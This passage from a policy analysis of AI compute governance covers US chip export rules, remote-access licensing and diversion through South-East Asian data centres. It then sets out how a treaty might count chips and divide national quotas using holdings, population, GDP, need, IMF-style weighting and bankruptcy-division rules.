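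This limit was a ratio, like the naval ones. If American customers bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000, or a third of the combined total. That 50% ratio is well above China's actual holdings, which are about 14% of America's, but it covered only older chips. American companies could buy newer chips without limit, and as they switched to those and bought fewer H200s, Chinese customers would be allowed fewer too.

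A cap set as a ratio doesn't require anyone to forecast how fast the market will grow, but the party being limited has no control over the figure the cap depends on. In this case, purchases by Nvidia's American customers would have determined how much China could buy, and those customers had no reason to consider China.

It is also unclear how much China wanted the chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). But Chinese companies wanted it for their data centres abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s to install in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. That is more than seven times what the Diffusion Rule's basic caps would have allowed the three countries combined. BIS returned the applications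 without a decision.

### Licences for data centres with Chinese customers

The administration reportedly drafted a broader rule in March 2026, with thresholds at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips, but it did not take effect. Until November, general licence requirements for advanced chips still covered only about 40 countries and Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

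On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim rule that formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country caps, which BIS said the government had never enforced. The new rule, which took effect three days later, focused instead on who uses the chips.

Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, and ChinaTalk estimates that these supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. This threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single small buyer import without a licence. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's computing across several linked sites.

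The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it later uses its chips to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS may not have the power to do this. It had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

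The November rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thought buyers there were unusually likely to pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.

All five countries had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. Their buyers now face no national cap, but there is also no amount that BIS is expected to approve. BIS will decide case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, has not said what factors it will consider for the data-centre licences. For a company planning a data centre in Malaysia, this could easily be worse than a cap, because under a cap investors know how much they can count on.

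### Diversion through third countries

The Diffusion Rule and the November rule were both meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The Diffusion Rule limited the number of chips in places where smuggling or resale seemed likely. The November rule requires suppliers to find out who the final customer is and treats a data centre's refusal to answer as a warning sign.

A cap is easier to administer than customer checks because officials can add up licences without investigating every buyer. But it restricts honest buyers as much as dishonest ones, and a smuggler can work within it. Customer checks are better targeted, provided customers answer truthfully. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, amid suspicions that computing power was reaching Chinese firms through intermediaries. The company reportedly bought at least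 $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

The November rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks videos or products for users. According to ChinaTalk, most of the rented capacity it tracks is in the Malaysian state of Johor, and the operator of the two largest sites there gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS accepts that those chips are used to recommend videos, much of that capacity could be exempt. To check, inspectors would have to see what software the chips were running.

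ChinaTalk estimates with a rough model that each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's most capable clusters by a little over a month by the end of 2028. It doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule strictly. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

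National quotas under a treaty would run into the same problem. If Malaysia rented most of its quota to Chinese companies, China would have the use of more compute than its own quota. The rules may at least produce better records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

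### Quotas that one government can change

Before 2025, Malaysia faced no general licence requirement for advanced chips. Without giving Malaysia a vote, the United States introduced a cap in January 2025, said in May that it would not enforce it, and in November 2026 imposed a licence requirement with no numerical limit. A large data centre can take years to plan and build, so a company could easily have started one before the cap and finished it under the new licence requirement.

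The Washington Naval Treaty required a country to give two years' notice before leaving. Middle-group countries could bargain with the US government over the size of their caps, but they had no comparable protection if it changed its mind. The November rule could also change soon, since BIS was taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

A treaty would make sudden changes harder, but the United States would still control supply. If India had a quota of five units and the US government refused to license the exports, India would be allowed to own chips it could not buy. Countries without their own chip industry would therefore have good reason to ask for a promise of supply along with their quota, and for some remedy if the supplier broke that promise.

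## Deciding what counts, whose it is and from what date

Before negotiators can apply any formula, they need a table of who holds how much compute. To draw one up, they have to agree on a unit of measurement, a rule for assigning each chip to a country, and a date for the count. Each choice can change a country's share substantially, so governments would probably argue over all three.

### The unit

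The simplest unit is the chip, which inspectors can count by serial number. But if every chip used up the same amount of quota, countries would fill their quotas with the most powerful chips they could get. H100-equivalents and TPP avoid this by measuring how fast a chip does arithmetic. By CSIS's figures, an Nvidia GB300 has about 3.8 times the TPP of an H100.

People define an H100-equivalent in different ways. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues define the unit as the H100's 16-bit speed or its TPP, treating the two as equivalent. They are for an H100 but not for a GB300, which is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers. US rules base TPP on a chip's best score across number formats, which makes a GB300 worth 3.8 H100s. By Nvidia's published 8-bit or 16-bit speeds, it is worth only about 2.5. A treaty that didn't specify the number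 format would leave a third of the chip's value open to dispute.

Arithmetic speed also leaves out memory. To run a finished model, a chip has to keep reading the model's internal numbers from memory, so its memory bandwidth (how much data it can read per second) often limits how fast it can serve users. The think tank IFP describes Nvidia's H20 as a downgraded chip designed to comply with US export thresholds. By Nvidia's specifications, it has about 15% of the H200's processing power but 83% of its memory bandwidth. Huawei's 910C trails the H200 more evenly. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the H200 about 32% ahead in processing power and 50% ahead in memory bandwidth.

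Suppose three countries hold 1,000 chips each, all of one type:

| Holdings | Share of chips | Share of TPP | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: 1,000 H200s | 33% | 52% | 40% |
| Country B: 1,000 Huawei 910Cs | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Country C: 1,000 H20s | 33% | 8% | 33% |

If quotas follow existing holdings, Country C can keep its H20s under either measure, but the measure affects how many chips it can replace them with. It could swap its 1,000 H20s for 150 H200s under a quota in TPP, or for 833 under a quota in memory bandwidth.

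Scher and colleagues think operations per second matter more than memory, which is reasonable for an agreement that mainly limits training. They would still require monitoring for any cluster that exceeds either the processing power or the memory of 16 H100s. A cluster of 14 standard H20s would exceed the memory limit, but it would take more than 106 to exceed the processing limit.

Memory deserves more weight in quotas that also cover running models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of compute therefore rose by about three-quarters, and a cap measured in 8-bit H100-equivalents would not have counted that increase.

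Electrical power is the easiest measure to check from outside, since data centres already have meters. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 70 megawatts could power at most 100,000 of them. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. He found no published study of how often inspectors would raise false alarms if they relied on power use. A quota in megawatts would also let countries with more efficient chips do more computing.

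A meter built into each chip could count the operations it performs, which would let a treaty limit use instead of ownership. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. For now, the most practical unit is probably an H100-equivalent measured in a fixed number format, along with a separate memory limit and power readings as a check.

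### Whose chip it is

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese company. The chips count against Malaysia's quota if the rules go by where the chips are, America's if they go by where the owner is based, and China's if they go by where the user is based.

This arrangement is common. Chinese demand for rented chips helped put Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Epoch AI tracks compute at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of it. The American investment firm Bain Capital backs the operator of one of the Johor sites.

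ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, so China's holdings depend on whether compute is counted by location or by user. In the illustrative world of 100 units, China has 10 units on its own territory. If those are four-fifths of what it uses, it rents another 2.5 abroad. Counting by user would raise China's holdings to 12.5 units. If the rented chips are all outside the United States, it would also reduce the combined holdings of the EU, India and the rest of the world from 18 units to 15.5.

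The estimate is uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third. A share of one third would give China 15 units. ChinaTalk has since built a new model, but even in that model, rented chips make up a third of the compute that China can use to train the most advanced AI models, because they tend to be in larger clusters.

Whichever rule negotiators choose, they should use it both to set quotas and to enforce them. If they set China's quota by user, at 12.5 units, but enforced it by location, China could install 12.5 units at home and keep renting 2.5 abroad.

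Location is the easiest of the three to verify, because inspectors can visit a building. It is also the best guide to the risk of breakout. If China left the agreement, it would keep the chips on its territory, but Malaysia could cut off China's access to the chips it rented there. The main weakness of counting by location is that a country can use far more compute than its quota by renting chips abroad. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their ban on selling chips to countries outside the agreement would not stop those countries from renting them, and suggest that a stricter version could ban renting too.

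Ownership can be hard to determine because one company may own the building, another may own the chips inside, and a third may use them. Megaspeed, the chip buyer under US criminal investigation, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts of space in Malaysia from the Bain-backed operator. If it had installed its own chips there and rented them to a Chinese company, an allocator would have had to decide whether to attribute the chips to the building's owner, the chips' owner or the final customer. Epoch AI's ownership figures would not settle such a case, because Epoch AI assigns chips to owners without strict legal criteria.

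Counting by user comes closest to measuring who benefits, but the records are limited. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five leading developers. Even for these, it is unclear what counts as use when another company runs a developer's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that such decisions may change a developer's total by around 10–25%.

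Users can also change overnight. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease of 100,000 chips in early November 2026. The lease was reportedly due to run for five years. Under a user rule, the cancellation would have removed all of those chips from China's account without any chip moving.

According to National Law Review, the US licensing rule for rented compute treats a user as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A treaty could borrow that test. By default it could count chips where they are located, but move large rentals from the host's account to the user's so that each chip is counted once. Smaller rentals would stay with the host because checking every customer would be impractical.

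### The baseline date

Negotiators could announce that quotas will depend on the chips each country holds a year from now. This would give everyone time to prepare an accurate count, but also a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the deadline.

Suppose India holds two of the world's 100 units, and the total is on course to reach 250 within a year. If India keeps pace, it will have five units, or 2%. If it buys five more than that, it will have ten out of 255, or almost 4%. One year of extra spending would therefore nearly double its quota under a grandfathering formula. The chips in this example would wear out after four years, but India could keep replacing them for as long as the formula lasted.

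If every country did the same, their shares might barely change, but the world would have many more chips when the cap took effect. Factories could not fill every order, so each country's share would also depend on who controlled supply. The United States could refuse export licences to its rivals while its own companies kept buying. The US export-control agency, BIS, has returned applications in which ByteDance and Alibaba asked to install 1.12 million H200s in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk estimates that those chips would have added roughly as much compute as China's entire rented pool.

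A baseline date in the past stops anyone from buying chips to increase their share, but it penalises countries that started late, including those that didn't know a treaty was coming. At recent growth rates, a baseline one year in the past would leave out about three-fifths of today's compute. By ChinaTalk's count, sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, all of which a 1 January baseline would exclude.

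Negotiators could compromise by averaging holdings over several dates. With an average over eight quarters, a rush to acquire compute in the last quarter would count for only an eighth as much. Late starters would still lose, though less than under a single date two years back. It might be better to use the last quarter before serious talks became public, and provide separately for countries that had little compute by then.

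Whatever date is chosen, some chips will be on order or in transit. Counting orders would be a mistake, because a company can place an order cheaply and cancel it later. In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan noted reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so including the orders could have roughly doubled China's baseline, even if the chips never arrived.

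Counting only installed chips would leave out any that a company kept in a warehouse. It would be safer to count every finished chip with a serial number and assign those in transit to their destination country if they arrive soon. A recent model is the November US rule, which, according to WilmerHale, let shipments already on their way continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days. Unfinished chips could count against the first year's production cap. Companies that had paid for them would object, much as Japan did over the unfinished *Mutsu*.

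Scher and colleagues would treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, which prevents a country from pretending that working chips have failed. At the baseline, however, this rule would give extra quota to anyone with many broken chips. Only chips that pass a test should count when quotas are set, even if broken chips count against those quotas afterwards.

### Hidden chips and the cost of honesty

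Estimates for China are the most uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because the figures cover only verified systems. Estimates of domestic production also vary widely. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. If all the chips were 910Cs, the difference would be about 450,000 H100-equivalents.

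Smuggled chips are also hard to count. Epoch AI estimated their number in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of resale inside China. The results overlapped substantially, which makes the estimate more credible, but the top of the combined range is more than five times the bottom.

China would know more about its own stock of chips than foreign analysts do, but whether it would declare everything depends partly on the formula for setting quotas. Suppose it holds 10 units, three of them smuggled, and a formula based on population or economic size gives it a quota of 10. If it declares all 10, it can't buy any more. If it hides the smuggled ones, it declares seven, legally buys three more and ends up with 13 instead of 10.

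Grandfathering reduces this problem. If China declares 10 units, it gets a quota of 10. If it hides three, it gets a quota of seven and still has 10 in total, but it cannot legally replace the hidden chips when they wear out, so after four years it would be down to seven.

The United States might refuse to give China credit for smuggled chips, since giving credit would reward the smugglers. But if those chips counted against China's quota without adding to it, China would have to scrap three units as soon as it declared the chips. An amnesty would be unfair to countries that obeyed the export rules, but it would probably produce a more accurate count.

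Penalties could also make hiding chips less attractive. If inspectors have a probability *p* of finding a hidden chip, and they confiscate it and also cut the country's quota by *m* chips, the expected gain from hiding it is (1 − *p*) − *pm* chips. This is negative only if *m* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the country would have to lose more than four chips of quota for each hidden chip found.

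### Building the register

Scher and colleagues describe how governments could find and register chips. Owners of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to report them. Officials would check these reports against several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. They would also use satellite images, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers to look for unreported chips.

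The timetable starts with the largest sites. Authorities would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 could take two years. Most chips are in large clusters, so authorities would find the majority quickly. But this timetable is hard to reconcile with the draft agreement's 120-day deadline for a complete register.

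Waiting for the register would give the parties a poor baseline, because at the recent growth rate the world's stock would increase by about a third in 120 days. Officials could use sales records to help reconstruct an earlier total. They would take the chips sold to each country and subtract those since destroyed or moved abroad. Any gap between that figure and the country's declaration would need an explanation.

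Chips that go missing without explanation could count against the country of their last recorded sale. This would encourage governments to look for them, but chips that smugglers had taken to China might then count against Malaysia. Leaving missing chips out would also be risky, because the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for are equivalent to half of China's 10 units.

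Scher and colleagues designed their register to monitor chips, not to divide them. Each entry must give the chips' location, type, quantity and connections to each other, and their serial numbers where available. It does not have to name the owner or the customer, so negotiators who wanted to assign rented chips to the customers using them would have to add both.

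## Choosing a formula for national quotas

Negotiators who have a record of every country's compute still need a rule for setting quotas. They could base it on the compute a country already holds, its population, the size of its economy or how much more compute it needs. In the illustrative world of 100 units, the United States would get 72 if quotas were based on current holdings and four if they were based on population.

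If negotiators capped chip production without agreeing on a formula for national quotas, chips would go to the buyers who could pay the most. Sastry and colleagues warn that a production cap would probably raise prices and hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute. They add that a cap alone would not help governments choose who gets chips, except by pricing some buyers out.

No government has tried these formulas on chips. Climate researchers, however, have long argued over how to divide the carbon dioxide that countries may still emit, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, uses a weighted formula to guide its members' quotas.

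### The 100-unit example

The table gives each party's percentage of the world total. With a cap of 100 units, each percentage is also the quota that party would get if negotiators used that measure alone.

| | United States | China | European Union | India | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | 72 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Population | 4 | 17 | 5 | 18 | 56 |
| GDP | 26 | 17 | 18 | 4 | 35 |

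These numbers are illustrative. The American and Chinese holdings follow Epoch AI's latest estimates. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of European AI capacity, assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute. The split between India and the rest of the world is a guess. The population and GDP figures are rounded, and GDP is converted at market exchange rates.

If C is the cap and sᵢ is country i's share, its quota is qᵢ = sᵢ × C. The shares have to add up to one.

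### Existing holdings

Under grandfathering, a country's share is sᵢ = hᵢ/H, where hᵢ is the compute it holds and H is the world total. The best argument for this formula is that it disrupts the least. Owners bought their chips expecting to use them, and their customers depend on the services those chips run. Grandfathering also spares negotiators an argument about what each country needs, as it did at the Washington naval conference.

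Climate research shows how much disruption grandfathering can avoid. Global warming rises roughly in line with total carbon dioxide emissions to date, so any temperature limit implies a fixed amount that countries may still emit. *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions* (Raupach and Davis, 2014) calculates how fast each region would have to cut its emissions for an even chance of staying within 2°C. Under grandfathering, which divides the remaining amount by current emissions, all regions would have to cut at similar rates, near the global figure of 5.5% a year. Dividing it by population would require cuts of 1.4% a year in Africa and over 15% a year in North America.

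Part of the difficulty is that power stations last for decades. North America, Europe and China would exceed their equal per-person quotas just by running the ones they had already built until the end of their normal lives. This argument is weaker for chips. If a quarter of the stock wears out each year, as in the illustrative world, a country can greatly reduce its holdings in a few years by not replacing every chip that fails.

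The main objection to grandfathering is that it rewards countries for being ahead, whatever the reason. Raupach and Davis point out that sharing by current emissions would leave developing countries with little access to the energy they need to grow. Basing quotas on current chip holdings would also write the effect of US restrictions on chip sales to China into a treaty. Those restrictions have been in place for years, and China would probably hold more than 10 units without them.

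Supporters of grandfathering can reply that a formula could give today's holdings a large weight at first and reduce it later. That answers the complaint that grandfathering makes current shares permanent, but supporters who make this reply also concede that holdings are a practical basis for quotas rather than a moral one.

In climate talks, poorer countries can argue that rich countries caused most of the warming and should get less of the remaining emissions budget. It is harder to argue that past chip purchases did comparable harm. Cutting the American quota on these grounds would require evidence that the leading AI countries had harmed other countries.

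### Population

Dividing the supply equally per person gives country i the share sᵢ = pᵢ/P, its population divided by the world's. The moral argument for this formula is borrowed from the case for sharing the atmosphere equally. Nobody made the atmosphere, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else.

The obvious objection is that companies made the chips, whereas nobody made the air. Nvidia designed the chips, TSMC manufactured them, and customers paid for them, so people can have an equal claim to the air without having one to someone else's data centre.

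But a treaty would distribute permission to hold chips, and India would still have to pay Nvidia for every chip it bought. The permission would be valuable only because governments had agreed to limit the total. No company created that value, so a company's past investment is not an obvious reason to give its country a larger quota. This argument is weaker for chips already installed than for future ones, because an owner who loses quota for an existing data centre has to scrap or sell chips it paid for.

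Sastry and colleagues mention two more arguments for sharing. Everyone bears some of the risk from AI, so everyone should get some of the benefit. People all over the world also created the data that developers train on. Both arguments concern the benefits of AI rather than the hardware, so they would support a share of the profits, or free access to AI services, just as well as a share of the chips.

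A more practical objection is that equal shares would change too much at once. The United States would lose 68 of its 72 units, while India would go from two to 18. If a unit is 1% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, India would have to install about 3.2 million more. Those chips would draw over two gigawatts even if each used no more power than an H100.

Climate campaigners tried to solve this problem with a scheme called contraction and convergence, which Aubrey Meyer developed at the Global Commons Institute in London. The world's total emissions shrink each year, which is the contraction. Each country's share starts at its current level and moves towards an equal amount per person by an agreed date, which is the convergence. In a straight-line version with T years to convergence, the share in year t is:

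sᵢ(t) = (1 − t/T) × hᵢ/H + (t/T) × pᵢ/P

If T were ten years, then after five years the United States would have 38 of the 100 units, China 13.5, the European Union 5, India 10 and the rest of the world 33.5. Most of the bargaining would be over T, since India would want a short T and the United States a long one. Negotiators would also have to fix the year of the population count, or a country could gain quota by increasing its population. Raupach and Davis used the populations projected for when the world reaches nine billion people, which favours regions whose populations are still growing quickly.

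The idea attracted serious support. *C&C in Garnaut Report*, an extract from an Australian climate review, says that India promoted it and that official advisers in Germany and Britain discussed it favourably. In 1998, the Global Commons Institute reported that India and China would accept international emissions trading only if it led to equal entitlements per person. The institute was not a neutral source, because it was campaigning for equal entitlements itself. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, set richer countries' targets as percentages of their past emissions and included no per-person entitlements.

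### Economic size

The GDP formula sets each country's share at sᵢ = gᵢ/G, its output divided by the world's. The best argument for it is that a large economy usually has the electricity, engineers and customers to put chips to use. Statistical agencies also publish GDP already, and a government can't hide its economy the way it could hide a stock of chips.

Critics can object that allocating compute by GDP gives the most to countries that are already rich. AI may also raise a country's GDP, which would increase its quota and raise its GDP again. Negotiators could break that loop by basing quotas on GDP from a fixed year before the treaty, but rich countries would keep their initial advantage.

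Some climate proposals instead treat a high GDP as a reason for a smaller share. Under Greenhouse Development Rights, for example, richer countries have to make larger cuts because they can afford them. A high GDP can therefore justify a larger or smaller quota, depending on whether negotiators care more about where chips would be productive or about which countries can best do without them.

The choice between GDP and grandfathering matters less for carbon than for compute. Raupach and Davis found that current emissions and GDP have broadly similar effects on shares, because both rise with a country's development, so they mostly left GDP out. Compute is much more concentrated. In the example, the United States has 72% of the chips but 26% of the GDP, so it would lose nearly two-thirds of its quota if negotiators switched from grandfathering to GDP.

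The choice of exchange rate also affects countries' shares. Market rates understate how much people can buy in poorer countries, where many things are cheaper. Purchasing-power-parity rates, which correct for this, would raise India's share from 4 to about 8 percent and cut the American share from 26 to about 15 percent. But chips sell at world prices, which is a good reason to prefer market rates here.

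### Need

No standard measure of a country's need for compute exists. One simple approach is to measure how far its share of compute holdings falls short of its share of population, so that nᵢ = pᵢ/P − hᵢ/H, or zero if the result is negative. Each country then gets a share of the supply equal to its shortfall divided by the sum of all the shortfalls. In the example, China is seven units short, India 16 and the rest of the world 45. They would get 10, 24 and 66 of the 100 units, and the United States and the European Union would get nothing.

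Quotas could be based on need. Sastry and colleagues argue that unequal access to compute makes it harder for poorer countries to benefit from AI, and that giving them more could reduce global inequality. A few thousand chips may also do more good in a country that has almost none than in Texas, which already has many.

They are nonetheless doubtful about simply reserving chips for delivery to poorer countries. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity, water and specialist knowledge, and a country short of those could end up with chips it can't run. They also note that many economists would rather give people money than goods.

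Supporters of a need formula have a good answer to the objection about money, which is that under a binding cap more spending cannot produce more chips, and a country with money but no quota could not legally buy any. The objection about electricity is harder to answer, although a country could use its share as computing time on machines elsewhere.

The shortfall formula would also give China a tenth of any compute that negotiators allocated by need, even though China is already the second-largest holder. An income test would exclude better-off countries, but governments would argue over where to set the cutoff.

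Need is easier to defend as a basis for dividing a small part of the cap. If negotiators distributed 90 units by holdings and 10 by need, the United States would get 64.8 units and India would get 4.2, more than twice what it has now.

### Combining the measures

Raupach and Davis thought a compromise between current emissions and population was the most viable option for carbon. They used a single weight, w, which runs from zero for pure grandfathering to one for equal shares per person:

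sᵢ = (1 − w) × hᵢ/H + w × pᵢ/P

It is easy to add GDP. With weights a, b and c that add up to one, the formula becomes:

sᵢ = a × hᵢ/H + b × pᵢ/P + c × gᵢ/G

Suppose negotiators weight holdings at 50% and population and GDP at 25% each. The American quota is then half of 72, plus a quarter of 4, plus a quarter of 26, or 43.5 units. The table shows all five parties' quotas under these weights and three other sets.

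| Weight on holdings / population / GDP | United States | China | European Union | India | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 60.6 | 11.4 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 17.9 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 43.5 | 13.5 | 8.25 | 6.5 | 28.25 |
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 32 | 15.25 | 11.5 | 7 | 34.25 |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 26.5 | 15.25 | 8.25 | 10.5 | 39.5 |

Under the 50/25/25 formula, the United States would give up 28.5 units and India would more than triple its holdings. The United States would still have about 30 times as much compute per person as India, down from 162 times. The United States could make the reduction in two years without scrapping a working chip, because 36 of its 72 units would wear out in that time.

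Each party's interests are clearer when only one weight changes. This table shows how many units each would gain or lose if negotiators moved ten percentage points of weight from one measure to another:

| Change in weight | United States | China | European Union | India | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From holdings to population | −6.8 | +0.7 | 0 | +1.6 | +4.5 |
| From holdings to GDP | −4.6 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
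| From population to GDP | +2.2 | 0 | +1.3 | −1.4 | −2.1 |

The United States is the only party that loses when the formula gives less weight to holdings. If that weight has to fall, the United States would rather shift it to GDP than to population, and the European Union would agree. India would prefer population. China has 17% of both population and GDP, so it would have no direct stake in that choice and could offer its support to either side in exchange for concessions.

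A weakness of any blended formula is that negotiators can choose the quotas they want and then find weights that produce them. A government could do the calculations in minutes, and no moral theory justifies giving population a weight of 25% rather than 30%. The formula is still useful because governments must state a general rule and apply it to themselves as well as to their rivals.

### How the IMF combines measures

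The IMF has used a weighted formula in practice. According to the IMF, a member's quota determines the most it has to contribute, how many votes it has and how much it can borrow. The current formula has four parts:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| GDP | 50% |
| Openness to the world economy | 30% |
| Economic variability | 15% |
| International reserves | 5% |

The IMF also had to choose how to convert currencies, and it compromised by calculating GDP with a 60% weight on market exchange rates and a 40% weight on purchasing-power parity. In the 100-unit example, a similar mixture would give the United States a GDP share of about 22 instead of 26, and India between 5 and 6 instead of 4.

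Openness and variability could in principle indicate need, since a country that trades heavily or has unstable foreign income may be more likely to require a loan. The IMF's *Quota Formula Review Initial Considerations* compared both measures with members' need for its money. But Nguema-Affane (2014), in *The Principal Components Approach to Quota Formulation at the IMF*, found that openness and variability both correlate strongly with GDP and add very little to an index of economic size. So although the formula appears to balance four principles, it mostly measures economic size. Negotiators who wanted compute quotas to reflect need would have to choose a measure that does not rise with GDP.

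The IMF's quota formula gives no weight to population. In a 2015 paper, the IMF calculated that the formula would give emerging and developing countries a combined share of 48.7%, although they have about 85% of the world's people. The IMF also tested the effect of dropping variability from the formula and redistributing its weight. Governments would repeat this kind of exercise at every review of a compute treaty.

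The IMF also narrows the gap between large and small members with a "compression factor", raising each member's result to the power of 0.95 and then rescaling the shares to add up to 100%. With the 50/25/25 formula, the same step would reduce the American quota from 43.5 to 42.3 units and raise India's from 6.5 to 7. A lower power would narrow the gap further. At 0.5, the United States would get 31.4 units and India 12.1.

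Compression has a problem that a plain weighted average does not, because it rewards small parties even if they are parts of a larger one. The European Union would get 8.7 units as a single party, but its 27 members would get 10.1 in total if they counted separately and were all the same size.

The IMF uses the formula only as a guide. It says a new member gets a quota in the same range as those of existing members with similar economies. Members with larger quotas also have to contribute more. A compute treaty could likewise charge countries for each unit of quota, which would discourage them from claiming units they didn't plan to use.

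### When the cap is lower than existing holdings

Suppose the parties hold 100 units of compute between them. A stockpile cap of 100 would only freeze the total. If they want to slow AI development and set the cap at 50, they must eliminate half of their units.

If negotiators accept existing holdings as valid claims, they face what economists call a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem. A bankrupt company owes its creditors more than it has, and a judge has to divide what is left. The game theorist Barry O'Neill formalized the problem in 1982. Each party i has a claim cᵢ, and the claims add up to more than the amount available. The judge must divide the whole amount, giving each party between zero and its full claim.

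*Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic rules for dividing a capped supply among claimants. Under the proportional rule, each claimant gets the same percentage of its claim. Under equal awards, each gets the same amount, except that none gets more than it claimed. A claimant with claim cᵢ therefore receives xᵢ = min(cᵢ, α), and negotiators choose α so that the awards add up to the cap. Under equal losses, each claimant gives up the same amount, except that no award falls below zero. The award is then xᵢ = max(0, cᵢ − β), and negotiators choose β in the same way.

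| | United States | China | European Union | India | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 72 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Proportional | 36 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Equal awards | 22 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Equal losses | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under equal awards, everyone is first offered 10 units. India wants only two and the European Union only five, which leaves 13 over. The rest of the world takes one of these to reach its full 11, and the United States takes the other 12, for a total of 22. Under equal losses, everyone first loses 10 units. India and the European Union have fewer than that, so they lose all they have and the others have to lose more. The rest of the world loses its full 11, and the United States loses 22.

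Under equal losses, four of the five parties would get nothing. The rule makes sense when all the claims are large compared with the shortfall, but here the shortfall is several times larger than most of the claims. Under equal awards, the United States would absorb the whole cut and China would lose nothing, even though the treaty is meant to restrain both.

Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, studied an older solution. The Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, discusses how to divide an estate among three creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is 100, each gets a third. If it is 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, in proportion to their claims. If it is 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which puzzled scholars for centuries.

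Aumann and Maschler found the explanation in another passage, about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second concedes half the garment to the first, so only the other half is in dispute. They split that half equally, so the first gets three-quarters of the garment and the second gets one-quarter. The strange numbers in the bankruptcy case follow if every pair of creditors divides its combined award this way.

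When the estate is half of the total claims, this rule gives every creditor half of its claim, so it matches the proportional rule at a cap of 50 but not at other caps. For any cap between 19.5 and 80.5, the four smaller parties would get half of their claims, or 14 units in total, and the United States would get the rest. If the parties tightened the cap from 60 to 40, the American quota would fall from 46 to 26 and the other quotas would not change.

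Aumann and Maschler also suggest that any part of a claim above the value of the whole estate may be irrelevant, because a creditor cannot receive more than that. The United States holds 72 units, but only 50 would be available. If negotiators counted its claim as 50 and then made proportional cuts, it would get about 32 units instead of 36, and China would get 6.4 instead of 5.

### Whether a bloc counts as one claimant

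The example treats the United States as one claimant and the rest of the world, well over 100 countries, as another. This grouping makes no difference under the proportional rule, because a claim gets the same total whether or not it is split, but it makes a large difference under the other two rules.
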